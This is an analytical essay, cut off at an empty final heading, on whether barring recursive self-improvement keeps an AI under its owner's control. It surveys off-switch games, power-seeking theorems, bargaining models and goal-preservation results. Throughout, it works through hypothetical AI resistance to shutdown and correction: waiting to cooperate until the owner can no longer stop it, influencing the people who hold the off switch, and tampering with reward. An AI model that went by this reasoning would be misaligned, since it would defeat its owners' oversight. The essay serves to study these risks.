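# Would an AI that cannot improve itself stay under its owner's control, and can recursive self-improvement be prevented?

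## What self-improvement means and what the claim about owners says

Self-improvement, in artificial intelligence (AI), is any change by which an AI system raises its own capability or builds a more capable system to replace it. It becomes recursive self-improvement when each improved system makes the next improvement. Researchers have discussed the idea since the 1950s, often worrying that the people who run a machine might lose control of it if it keeps raising its own capability.

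One answer to the worry about losing control of AI is to allow only AI that does not improve itself. The reasoning is roughly that an AI and its owner rarely have exactly the same goals. The owner here is the person, company or state that deploys the AI and has the right to direct it and switch it off. On this view, the difference in goals matters little while the AI is weak. As the AI improves itself, the best action for its own goals stops being the best action for the owner's, and the owner's goals come second. The strength of this reasoning depends heavily on what "improve itself" covers, which in turn depends on how people build AI systems.

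### What there is to improve

Most of today's leading AI systems use a neural network, a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a page of text, into an output, such as the next word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. A large model has billions of weights, and nobody writes them by hand. Engineers choose an architecture (how many layers the network has and how they connect), start with random weights and run a training program. The program feeds in text, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the real one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words, on thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. Later rounds of training reward helpful answers and solved tasks instead of accurate predictions.

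The developer then usually stops training the model and deploys it. A model is frozen if its weights do not change while it is in use. Most commercial models are frozen, so a conversation with one does not change the weights used in the next conversation.

On its own, a frozen model only turns input into output. To have it do longer tasks, programmers turn it into an agent by adding code, tools, memory and instructions, together called scaffolding. The scaffolding lets the model run searches and programs, saves its notes to a file, loads them again the next day, and starts a new step when the last one ends. So even if an owner freezes the model's weights, the scaffolding can still change.

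### The routes

*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) lists about thirty ways an AI could improve itself. Most fall into five categories: code and architecture, weights, scaffolding and memory, hardware, and successors.

The oldest idea of a self-improving machine is a program that rewrites its own code. Turchin notes that a program may crash if it overwrites the lines it is executing, so it has to edit a copy and restart. Neural networks pose another problem, because their skill is mostly in the weights and a changed architecture usually needs a new training run before it is useful. The most important code to improve is therefore often the training code, since a better training procedure produces a better next model.

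Changing the weights means more training. Turchin points out that for a neural network, learning and changing the program are much the same, though many writers leave learning out of the definition of self-improvement because even narrow AI programs learn. His example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that surpassed the best human players after several hours of training against itself. But AlphaZero did not invent its training procedure, and training did not improve that procedure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, drew this distinction in a mailing-list message on seed AI. In "weak" self-improvement, an already powerful outside process makes the improvements and does not become more powerful by doing so. A system that chose its own training data and ran its own training would be closer to strong self-improvement.

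An agent can also improve without changing its weights, by writing itself clearer instructions, building a tool, or keeping a record of what failed. Turchin thought a confined AI would most likely improve this way, because it could not buy chips and might have no access to its own code, but could still form rules about its rules. He cites Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that worked on its own rules of thumb. This kind of self-improvement is probably the hardest for an owner to block, because writing notes and small programs is a large part of what people use agents for.

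The simplest way for an AI to improve itself is to get more hardware, either faster chips or more copies running side by side. Turchin guesses that an AI might multiply its hardware a hundredfold or a thousandfold, with diminishing returns as it adds copies. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, did not count such purchases as recursive, because a system that buys more memory performs better without getting better at improving itself. For that, it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory.

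The remaining route is to build a successor, a new AI system that an existing one designs or helps to build. Developers already work this way when they train a new model instead of repairing the old one. Yampolskiy noticed that a program which rewrites itself often enough may keep almost none of its original code, which makes it hard to say what "self" refers to. He therefore described the process as one system creating a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. This is a sensible reason to count successors as self-improvement, and a rule against a model changing its own weights would prevent very little if the model could still train its replacement.

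A program can modify itself without improving. Yampolskiy's example is a computer virus that rewrites its own code to escape detection but still does the same thing.

### One improvement or a chain of them

Yampolskiy's test for recursion is whether the system "gets better at getting better". Many systems that work on themselves don't meet this test. For example, when a program that speeds up other programs is run on its own code, Yampolskiy suggests that the first pass might bring a gain of 20 percent and the second 3 percent, with no gain after a few more passes.

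The feedback factor, *r*, is the further improvement that each unit of improvement brings about. Here 20 points brought 3 more, so *r* is 0.15. If *r* stayed at 0.15, the chain would die out, and the gains would add up to 20 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = 20 / (1 − *r*), or about 23.5 points, however many passes followed. If *r* stayed at 1 or above, the sum would grow without limit and the process would sustain itself.

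Turchin objects to comparing self-improvement with the neutrons in a nuclear chain reaction, as writers on the subject often do. Neutrons are physical things that multiply, but an intelligence score is only a measurement, and someone has to test each new version to find out whether it is better. He reports that confirming a 1 percent improvement in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games, or about a day on a home computer. Even that seems optimistic, because in his example the new version wins 5,050 games and loses 4,950. If no games are drawn, luck alone would typically put the wins of an equally strong program about 50 above or below 5,000.

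The usual argument for a long chain is by induction, and Yampolskiy takes it from the philosopher David Chalmers. If an AI can produce a slightly more capable AI, and that one can do the same, then after enough generations the result is far beyond human ability. The argument depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next AI. This comes close to assuming that the feedback factor is at least 1. J. Storrs Hall similarly argued in *Self-Improving AI* (2007) that even if human intelligence is enough to create its equal, and that equal can create another, it does not follow that either can improve without limit.

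The claim about owners may not depend on a long chain of recursive improvements. Turchin supposes that each of his thirty kinds of improvement yields one doubling, without recursion, for a total gain of about a billionfold. That figure is unreliable because it assumes the gains multiply cleanly, and his evidence for this comes from computer chess, where the benefits of faster processors and of more processors do multiply. Still, a few one-off improvements could be enough to change what an AI can do to its owner.

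Yampolskiy separates direct recursion, in which the system makes every change itself, from an indirect kind, in which human scientists and AI programs design the next AI together. The AI company Anthropic uses a narrower definition, which the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) gives as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". In the same article, Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, compares the process to a family line in which someone asks an AI for a better child, then asks that child for a child. He adds that someone has to decide what counts as "better", and that if each generation may revise the answer, the AIs a few generations later could be quite unlike the first.

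Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement is too strict for a question about control, because it excludes a company with even one human engineer left in the process. Companies today run an improvement loop, a cycle in which people, AI systems and computing power produce the next AI system, which then joins the work. The AI systems' share of the work can grow for years before anyone could call them fully autonomous.

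### From Good to Omohundro

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought the result might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Good (1966), which many bibliographies date to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that this machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell people how to control it. People quote this condition less often than the conclusion.

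The mathematician John von Neumann had a similar idea about machines that build machines, published in 1966, after his death. Yampolskiy quotes him as saying that below a critical size, each machine produces something poorer than itself, while above that size the process can become explosive.

Yudkowsky later coined the term "seed AI". LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines it as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help, so that the first version can be quite limited. He was interested in the goals such a system would carry with it. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) told designers to assume that nobody can constrain an advanced AI by force, and to avoid any safety measure that depends on the AI having limited intelligence. He thought such measures might work well for a while but would fail completely in the long run. A ban on self-improvement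 is one such measure, so one of the field's founders had rejected this remedy by 2001.

Good and Yudkowsky described what a machine could do if it tried to improve itself. The best-known argument that it would try comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that almost any goal-driven system will seek to improve itself, because improvement helps with almost any goal. He listed this among several "drives", which the abstract defines as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". That definition allows that the drives might be counteracted, but in a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro called it "a hopeless task" to try to keep these systems from improving themselves.

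His view became the standard one. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, describes it that way before disputing it.

### The claim in five steps

No author is known to have stated the claim about owners in full, so the version below combines parts that different people have argued for.

1. The AI acts on goals or judgments that differ somewhat from its owner's.
2. Improvement gives the AI options on which the difference matters.
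3. Improvement also weakens owner control, meaning the owner's practical ability to direct, correct and stop the AI.
4. The AI then follows its own strategy where that strategy and the owner's conflict.
5. An AI that cannot improve itself stops at step 2 or step 3, so the owner stays in control.

The opening premise is usually supported by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, making an AI more intelligent will not by itself give it its owner's goals, though it does not follow that any particular AI's goals differ from its owner's. The premise also covers judgments, because an AI could share its owner's goal entirely and still disagree about the best way to reach it.

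One of Turchin's examples shows how step 2 works. Someone asks a robot to remove all the spheres from a room, and the robot counts a human head as a sphere. If the robot can lift only tennis balls, it may have this error for years without harming anyone. If it is then given a stronger arm, it kills its owner because of the same error. Divergence, where the best action by the AI's goals or judgment is not the best by the owner's, was possible from the start, but it became harmful only once the robot was stronger.

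Turchin supports step 3 by citing Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who expected that past some threshold an AI would develop so fast that its creators could no longer change its goals. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* summarizes the classic argument as ending with systems that humans cannot hope to control.

The best-known illustration of step 4 comes from Omohundro's talk. A chess robot that is switched off can't play chess, so a robot that chooses its actions by their effect on its chess will act to prevent being switched off. To have this reason to resist, the robot needs only the goal and some ability to foresee consequences, and it need not have improved itself. A weak robot would have the same reason but lack the means to act on it. Step 5 is therefore only the claim that the AI could not resist successfully, which is much weaker than the claim that it would have no reason to try.

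There is also a gap between step 5 and the earlier steps. Steps 2 and 3 depend on how capable the AI is, regardless of who improved it, but step 5 restricts only the improvements that the AI makes. An owner who installs a stronger model every year could end up with an equally capable AI that has never changed its own code. The restriction would still help, since a person could test each new model and refuse it. But Turchin concluded that an AI that does not improve itself could still endanger the whole world, and he treated slowing self-improvement as one of the last lines of defence, with other solutions still to be found.

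All of this concerns whether the owner would keep control if the restriction held. Whether anyone can enforce the restriction is a separate question. A ban might be impossible to enforce even if it would preserve control perfectly. It might also be easy to enforce on a given model but achieve little, because the model was already dangerous when it arrived. Omohundro's phrase "hopeless task" refers only to enforcement. Turchin was less pessimistic about enforcement and proposed several safeguards: values that rule out large changes to the self, hidden circuit breakers that halt the system at signs of danger, and locks on the source code and on expert knowledge of AI design. But he noted that these work only where someone installs them, and that another team could run its AI without them.

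## How the owner's best strategy and the machine's come apart

An AI and its owner can disagree about ends or about means. If they disagree about ends, the AI values some outcome that the owner doesn't. If they disagree about means, the AI wants what the owner wants but thinks the owner is about to make a mistake. In both cases, the AI does better by its own goals or judgment if the owner can't stop it. Giving the AI exactly the owner's goals would end every disagreement about ends, but disagreements about means would remain.

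### When the goals differ

Economists call the conflict over ends the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a company, relies on an agent, such as an employee, whose interests differ somewhat from its own, and uses wages and contracts to bring them closer. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) compare an AI and its owner to an employee and a company, but they think the AI, unlike the employee, has no inherent conflict with its owner. The conflict arises because nobody can specify in advance a reward that produces the right behaviour in every situation, much as no contract covers every case.

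An example with invented numbers shows how such a gap can stay hidden for a long time.

| Option | Worth to the machine | Worth to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 12 | 11 |
| C | 30 | −50 |

While only A and B are available, both parties choose B. The owner learns very little from watching the machine, because a machine with exactly the owner's goals would also choose B. Once C becomes available, the owner will try to stop the machine from carrying it out. Let *p* be the chance that the owner succeeds, in which case each side gets 0. The machine can then expect 30 × (1 − *p*) from C and 12 from B, so it prefers C if *p* is below 0.6. At *p* = 0.9, it expects only 3 from C and stays with B. At *p* = 0.3, it expects 21 and tries C, and the owner can expect to lose 35.

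Improvement may give the machine a new skill that adds C to the list, and greater speed or better concealment may lower *p*. But an upgrade by outside engineers also adds C, so new options don't distinguish self-improvement from other upgrades. The claim about owners therefore needs its third premise, that improvement weakens owner control, and it also needs the machine's own improvements to weaken control more than the engineers' would. That is plausible, because engineers can test the upgraded machine, discover C and tighten the monitoring before they deploy it, which raises *p* again. A machine that upgrades itself in the middle of a job may give nobody that chance. If the engineers test the machine and miss C, however, it makes no difference who upgraded it.

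The owner can also make failure worse for the machine. If the machine loses 20 when the owner stops it, instead of getting 0, then C is worth 30 − 50*p* and beats B only when *p* is below 0.36. A heavier penalty can partly make up for weak monitoring, as long as the machine has something it would mind losing.

### When the machine judges better

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built their off-switch game to study a machine whose only aim is to do what is good for a human, but which isn't sure what that is. For a given action, the machine can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The human knows what the action is worth, while the machine has only probabilities for what it might be worth.

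Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Waiting for an owner who never errs yields 6, because the owner allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. The machine therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone, because the owner's decision provides information the machine lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, whatever the probabilities, waiting for an owner who always chooses correctly is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes.

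Real owners make mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, let the human choose wrongly with a fixed probability, here called *e*. The owner then allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so waiting yields

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

This is more than 2 only when *e* is below 0.4. By the machine's calculation, having an owner who errs more often than that is worse than having no owner.

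The cut-off of 0.4 equals the machine's own chance of being wrong if it acts, because the stakes are equal on both sides. A machine that leans towards acting will wait only if the owner is less likely to be wrong than it is. If its judgment improves until it is 90 percent sure of an action, it will wait only for an owner who errs less than 10 percent of the time. So a machine that shares its owner's goals completely may still overrule the owner, and if its confidence is justified, this serves the owner's goals better than waiting. But suppose the machine is overconfident, believing it is 90 percent sure when the true figure is 60, and the owner errs 20 percent of the time. The machine acts and gets 2 on average, where waiting would have brought 4.

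In some cases almost everyone would want the machine to overrule the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. But a sufficiently capable machine might treat any owner much like that toddler.

One remedy is to make the machine less sure of what its owner wants, which strengthens its reason to wait. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from. Deference therefore probably reduces a capable machine's usefulness more than a simple one's. Their model covers only a single decision in which the owner's response is the machine's only source of information about the goal. They point out that a machine with other sources might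 disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

An owner can instead lower *e*, for example with better tools for checking the machine's plans. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) says that relying on a machine that lets people switch it off requires them to judge well whether it should stop and then act on that judgment. He doubts that either condition will hold, since an AI may be hard to assess and people who profit from it may be tempted to leave it running. Neither condition depends much on whether the machine improved itself.

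### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The example with A, B and C assumed that the machine preferred C. Omohundro's chess robot suggests that many goals would produce a similar preference. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes that suggestion mathematically.

Turner and colleagues used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function assigns each state a number, and a discount rate sets the weight given to later rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats. They define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent with an optimal policy could do from there on average over many possible reward functions, excluding the reward for its current state. If rewards are random numbers between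 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 per step on average, while an agent that can settle in the better of two states gets 2/3. Shutdown gives the agent little power because it is a state the agent can never leave.

The theorems rest on a counting argument. Suppose a machine can either shut down or keep running and settle in one of three other end states, and that it cares only about where it ends up. There are 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four end states. Shutdown has the highest value in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the machine does better to keep running, even if it has no instinct for survival. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if the options that follow one action include a copy of everything that follows another, then, under some conditions on the environment, the action with more options is optimal for at least as many reward functions.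 They note that many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have this structure.

The proof assumes that the number of states is finite, the agent behaves optimally, and the environment has certain symmetries. "Most reward functions" means most ways of shuffling rewards among states, whether or not any developer would train for them. The machine's goal still matters, and Conitzer proposes giving an AI the goal of being switched off. Turner and colleagues said they made no claims about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible, and they left the study of trained systems to later work.

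Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has a chapter extending the theory to learned policies. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes a 2023 paper by Krakovna and Kramar, who argued that an agent with a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Clark notes that this result is analytic rather than experimental, and that it assumes the agent has acquired such a goal. Clark thinks it is still an open question whether today's most advanced AI systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

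### From useful power to seized power

Even if power is useful for most goals, it doesn't follow that an AI will seize it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that doesn't mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

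In the example with A, B and C, this amounts to denying that C is worth 30. If the machine gives the owner's payoff half the weight of its own, C is worth 30 − 25 = 5 to it and B is worth 12 + 5.5 = 17.5, so it chooses B even if nobody can stop it. The machine's goals therefore needn't match the owner's perfectly for it to choose B, though the example doesn't show how likely a machine is to care that much about the owner's payoff.

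Thorstad makes three objections to the theorems. One is that they concern avoiding shutdown, which would help an AI take over if it wanted to but doesn't show that it wants to.

He then imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. If this predicts what AIs would do, there is an easy fix for the danger. If instead a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland is much the same as shutdown, then counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

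Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about any actual agent by shuffling its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those two values is mathematically possible, but he could not easily have turned out that way, and he thinks the same may be true of an AI with reasonably good training.

I think the Dreamland case is hard to answer if the theorems are meant as forecasts. The objection about shuffled values is less secure, because it depends on how well training works. Thorstad supports his optimism partly with a conversation in which the language model GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. That is weak evidence, since a model's answer to a hypothetical question may differ from what it does when given tools and a task, as the incidents of 2026 showed. The objection about shutdown matters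 less for loss of control than for human extinction, because an owner loses control as soon as the machine avoids shutdown, even if it has no goal of ruling anyone.

J. Dmitri Gallow reached a middle position by asking what an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. According to Clark, he found some bias towards preserving its desires and keeping options open, but concluded that the odds of the agent choosing to promote its own survival are no better than even. Clark instead argues, without assuming random desires, that if an agent treats its goal as settled and has to keep running to achieve it, the chance that someone will override it lowers its expected success, whatever the goal is. Clark concedes that this gives "an incentive, not a prediction". If every way of weakening oversight loses the agent more than it gains, the agent has only what Clark calls a regret. The machine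 facing *p* = 0.9 is in that position, since it would like C but does better with B.

Clark adds that the machine may not need to hurt anyone. It could make itself indispensable, or influence the few people who control the off switch so that they never use it. Option C might therefore look like excellent service. Clark accepts the off-switch game's conclusion that deferring can be better for an agent that is unsure of its goal.

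Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, reaches the opposite conclusion. In the paper's model, an AI earns one unit of reward per step, values each step's reward at 99 percent of the previous step's, and faces a 1 percent chance of shutdown at every step. It expects about 50 units in total if it cooperates, and 99 units minus any loss from the confrontation if it takes control at the start. Confrontation is therefore the better choice for the AI whenever that loss is less than about 49 units.

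Much of this large gap comes from assuming that the takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt ends in shutdown, even an attempt with no other downside is worth making only when its chance of success is above about 51 percent. Saklakov also assumes by definition that a misaligned AI has no aversion to harming or disempowering people, whereas Thorstad asks others to argue for this. Saklakov's claim that such an AI will avoid shutdown for "almost any reward function" is stronger than what Turner and colleagues proved. Still, the calculation shows that a small but permanent risk of shutdown can matter a great deal to a patient machine.

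### Cooperating until the balance shifts

A machine whose goal is C may have good reason to behave well for a long time. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, argue that an AI which turns on its owners early has to escape and improve itself at the same time, and that these conflict. Escaping requires a small, agile program focused on the outside world, while self-improvement takes a long time and requires a larger program focused on itself. An AI that rebels early also makes more enemies and has nobody to restart it if its self-improvement stalls. So they expect an AI that works with its owners to get ahead of one that fights them, but they warn that it might still turn on its owners after it has won. They cite a 2010 paper in which Shulman examined the prospects for this kind of early cooperation.

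Two rounds of the earlier example show why the machine can do better by waiting. Suppose the owner's chance of stopping C is 0.9 now and will be 0.2 after the next upgrade. If the machine tries C now, it can expect 3 from this round and will probably lose the next one. If it takes B now and C later, it can expect 12 + 24 = 36. The machine really is cooperative in the first round, but that is weak evidence of what it will do in the second. The same reasoning applies whether the machine or the owner makes the upgrade, as long as the machine expects to keep its goals.

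Perhaps the two sides could strike a deal before that happens. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a model that political scientists use to explain why wars occur even though both sides would usually do better to settle. Two parties divide a pot worth 1. If each has an even chance of winning a fight and fighting destroys 20 percent of the pot, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 0.4. For an owner and a machine, the fight might be an attempted shutdown that the machine resists.

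A deal can fail because the two sides disagree about the odds. If each gives itself a 70 percent chance of winning, each wants at least 0.56 of the pot, and together they want more than all of it. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between people and AIs, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the two sides have no past conflicts to learn from.

Bargaining can also fail when both sides know the odds but expect them to change. Suppose there are two rounds, each with a pot worth 1. A fight destroys 20 percent of what is at stake, and whoever wins a fight in the first round keeps what is left of both pots. The machine's chance of winning is 10 percent today and will be 90 percent tomorrow. By fighting today, the owner can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 per round, or 1.44 in total. If the owner waits, the machine can expect 0.72 from fighting tomorrow, so it won't settle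 for less, which leaves the owner at most 0.28. Even if the machine offers the entire pot today, the owner gets at most 1.28 in total. The machine can promise the owner a larger share tomorrow, but nothing will hold it to that promise, so the owner does better to fight today.

A deal is still possible if the shift is smaller. If the machine's chance of winning rises only from 10 to 30 percent, the owner can take the whole pot today and still expect 0.56 from fighting tomorrow. The total of 1.56 is more than the 1.44 the owner can expect from fighting today. Goldstein cites work by the political scientist James Fearon suggesting that rational parties may be able to keep bargaining through a gradual shift, and Goldstein regards sudden jumps in AI capability as among the most dangerous shifts.

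Self-improvement also makes bargaining harder because it may be the thing the parties are bargaining over. Any deal that lets the AI improve itself a little gives it slightly more power, and so a stronger position in the next negotiation. An off switch also shifts power, since an AI that accepts one becomes weaker. Goldstein compares this to two countries negotiating over high ground that would give either of them a military advantage.

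Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a shift in power: more data and computing power, abilities that appear suddenly in larger models, and recursive self-improvement. Only the last requires the AI to do the improving, so he proposes capping increases in AI capability, whatever their source. He also assumes that the AI's goals conflict with people's and that its power is roughly comparable to theirs. A much weaker AI would pose little risk, and a much stronger one would have little reason to bargain.

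### Cooperation without an enforcer

Economists have studied many dealings in which nobody can enforce a promise, and some of their conclusions are less gloomy. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) applies this work to a superintelligent AI that gives no weight to human welfare. Thompson supposes that the AI wants zinc, which people own, and asks when it would steal some. If people can punish theft, and punishing it leaves them better off than tolerating it, the AI trades for the zinc instead. Thompson then assumes that people lack this protection and looks for others.

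Competition is one reason an AI might not take everything it can. If people can move their production to a rival AI's territory, the local AI does better to take a little at a time than to drive them off. Even an AI without rivals may hold back, because people who lose everything stop producing. Suppose it can either take 100 now and 10 in every later period, or tax people 40 per period indefinitely. Taxing is better if the AI values the next period more than two thirds as much as this one. Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient, since it has no natural lifespan. That may be true of an AI that nobody can switch off, but a model that its developer plans to replace within months has much less reason to think ahead.

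In Thompson's harshest case, an AI deals with people only once. People can then produce just enough to live on and offer to make more if the AI pays in advance. It can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet, so if it values the future zinc enough, it pays. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if the AI is short-sighted and people can neither punish it nor leave. He cites extensive research on groups that cooperate without a state to enforce their agreements, and a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which an AI holds back because it might not be able to control its own helpers.

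Patience leads the AI to seize control in Saklakov's model, where people contribute only a risk of shutdown, but to look after people in Thompson's, where they produce something it wants. The two results are compatible, since an AI could first remove the off switch and then tax the people who used to hold the switch. Thompson accepts that human welfare gets worse with each protection he removes. He extends the argument to slavery, where a patient AI would feed its slaves and give them medical care because healthy people produce more. His argument is a reason to doubt that losing control means extinction, but it offers an owner little comfort, because people keep real control over the AI only in the case where they can still punish it.

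## What happens to goals when a system changes itself or builds a successor

If a machine cooperates today because it expects to achieve its goals after the next upgrade, it is relying on those goals to stay the same through the upgrade. How easily goals change also matters to the owner, because an owner who checked the first version knows little about the tenth if goals change easily, while a mistake in the first version may be permanent if they hardly change.

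### Why a system would keep its goals

Omohundro argued that goal-driven systems will try to preserve their goals. Suppose a chess program could change its goal from winning at chess to winning at draughts. It has to evaluate the change before making it, so it would use its current goal. A version with the new goal would win fewer chess games, so the program would reject the change. It would reject a successor designed to win at draughts for the same reason.

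Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized this argument and found that it works for only one of three kinds of agent. Each agent has a utility function, which scores how good an outcome is, and can replace that function or its policy at any step. In their example, an agent rewarded for winning at chess finds a bug in the text interface that lets it type a command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that gives the maximum score of 1 whatever happens.

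As a made-up example, suppose the agent wins 80 percent of its games now but would win 10 percent after the change, because it would no longer have any reason to play well.

| Agent | Goal it uses to score the future | Play it expects after the change | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | New | Makes no difference | 0.8 | 1 |
| Ignorant | Present | Same as now | 0.8 | 0.8 |
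| Realistic | Present | Worse | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it overlooks the change's effect on its own play, so it might ruin itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function.

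The proof assumes that the agent chooses perfectly, foresees how each modification will affect its later behaviour, and judges the results by its current goal. It also assumes that the goal neither rewards nor penalizes modification itself. Designers could penalize all modification, but that would also rule out harmless changes, such as faster code. The theorem covers only changes to the agent itself. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent might still tamper with the chessboard program so that it reports wins that never happened.

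### Stable goals can be the wrong ones

A realistic agent also resists its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified goal, because it counts the correction as a loss, just as it would count a switch to draughts. An agent that is supposed to learn its goal gradually may even modify itself to stop learning, because further learning could lead it away from its current goal. Everitt and colleagues concede that protection against self-modification is "of little consolation" if the original utility function is bad.

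Goal preservation helps the owner only if the first system's goals were right. A machine might value option C at 30 even though C would leave its owner 50 worse off. If the machine preserves its goals, it will still value C at 30 after ten upgrades, and by then it may be able to carry C out.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a more intelligent AI will repair whatever it counts as a flaw by its present standards, which may not include goals that humans consider bad. A serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined, for example, probably becomes more dangerous. People sometimes grow kinder as they learn more, but the supplement attributes this to motives they already had, which an AI may lack. Reflection could also remove decent goals that engineers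 had only partly instilled.

This argument is a good answer to anyone who expects intelligence alone to correct an AI's goals. It doesn't show that the first goals will be bad, and it is weaker for a machine that, like the one in the off-switch game, is unsure of its goal and so has a reason to accept correction.

### How small errors can grow

No real system chooses perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the same model but let the agent's plan fall short of the best plan by up to a small amount, ε, in total future value. The agent discounts the future, so with a discount factor of γ, a loss at step *t* counts at the start for only γᵗ⁻¹ of its full size. A modification that does great damage much later may therefore seem to cost almost nothing now. The agent can accept it as long as the discounted loss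 is no more than ε, which means that the actual loss at step *t* can be as large as

ε / γᵗ⁻¹.

The only other limit is the most the agent could obtain, which is 1 / (1 − γ) if each step is worth at most 1.

If the initial error ε is 0.01 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, for example, the most the agent could obtain is 10, and ε is a thousandth of that. The possible loss grows tenfold about every 22 steps and reaches the full 10 by step 67. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same ε, it takes 918 steps before the agent could lose everything, so a more patient agent deteriorates more slowly. An agent that can't modify itself and errs by at most ε in every situation never loses more than ε.

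Slightly imperfect knowledge, by contrast, causes only a limited loss. Suppose an agent always chooses perfectly, but its utility function may be wrong by up to ε = 0.01 at each step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, it can lose at most 2ε / (1 − γ), or 0.2 out of 10, and this limit doesn't grow with time. Tětek and colleagues found the same for an agent that has slightly wrong beliefs about the world or discounts the future too heavily. Such an agent still chooses the best policy according to its nearly correct knowledge, so it has no reason to switch to one that looks worse.

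But the limit of 0.2 applies only if the goal is nearly correct in every possible situation. It doesn't apply to the robot that counts a human head as a sphere, because that robot's goal is right in almost every situation but disastrously wrong in one.

Tětek and colleagues' exponential result is a worst case. They assume a fixed cap on the agent's error, though a more realistic model might allow large errors but make them rare. Their agent can make any modification at any time, runs indefinitely, and treats its own code as separate from the world it acts on. As in the work of Everitt and colleagues, its goal doesn't depend on whether it modifies itself. The agent also doesn't explicitly know how unreliable it is, and they ask whether one that did would be more reluctant to change itself.

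The result probably depends most on the assumption that the agent discounts the future. Tětek and colleagues point out that if people cared about the future as little as the agent does, they wouldn't need to worry about the late losses. The danger arises when designers add discounting for convenience, perhaps because planning far ahead takes too much computation, while the people affected care about later years as much as the present one.

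The model also assumes that nobody, including the owner, can correct the agent's goals, knowledge or behaviour. If the owner could restore the first version every 20 steps in the example above, the same formula would keep the possible loss below about 0.08. So the result is as much an argument for keeping systems correctable as against self-modification.

### Why a system can't simply prove its successor safe

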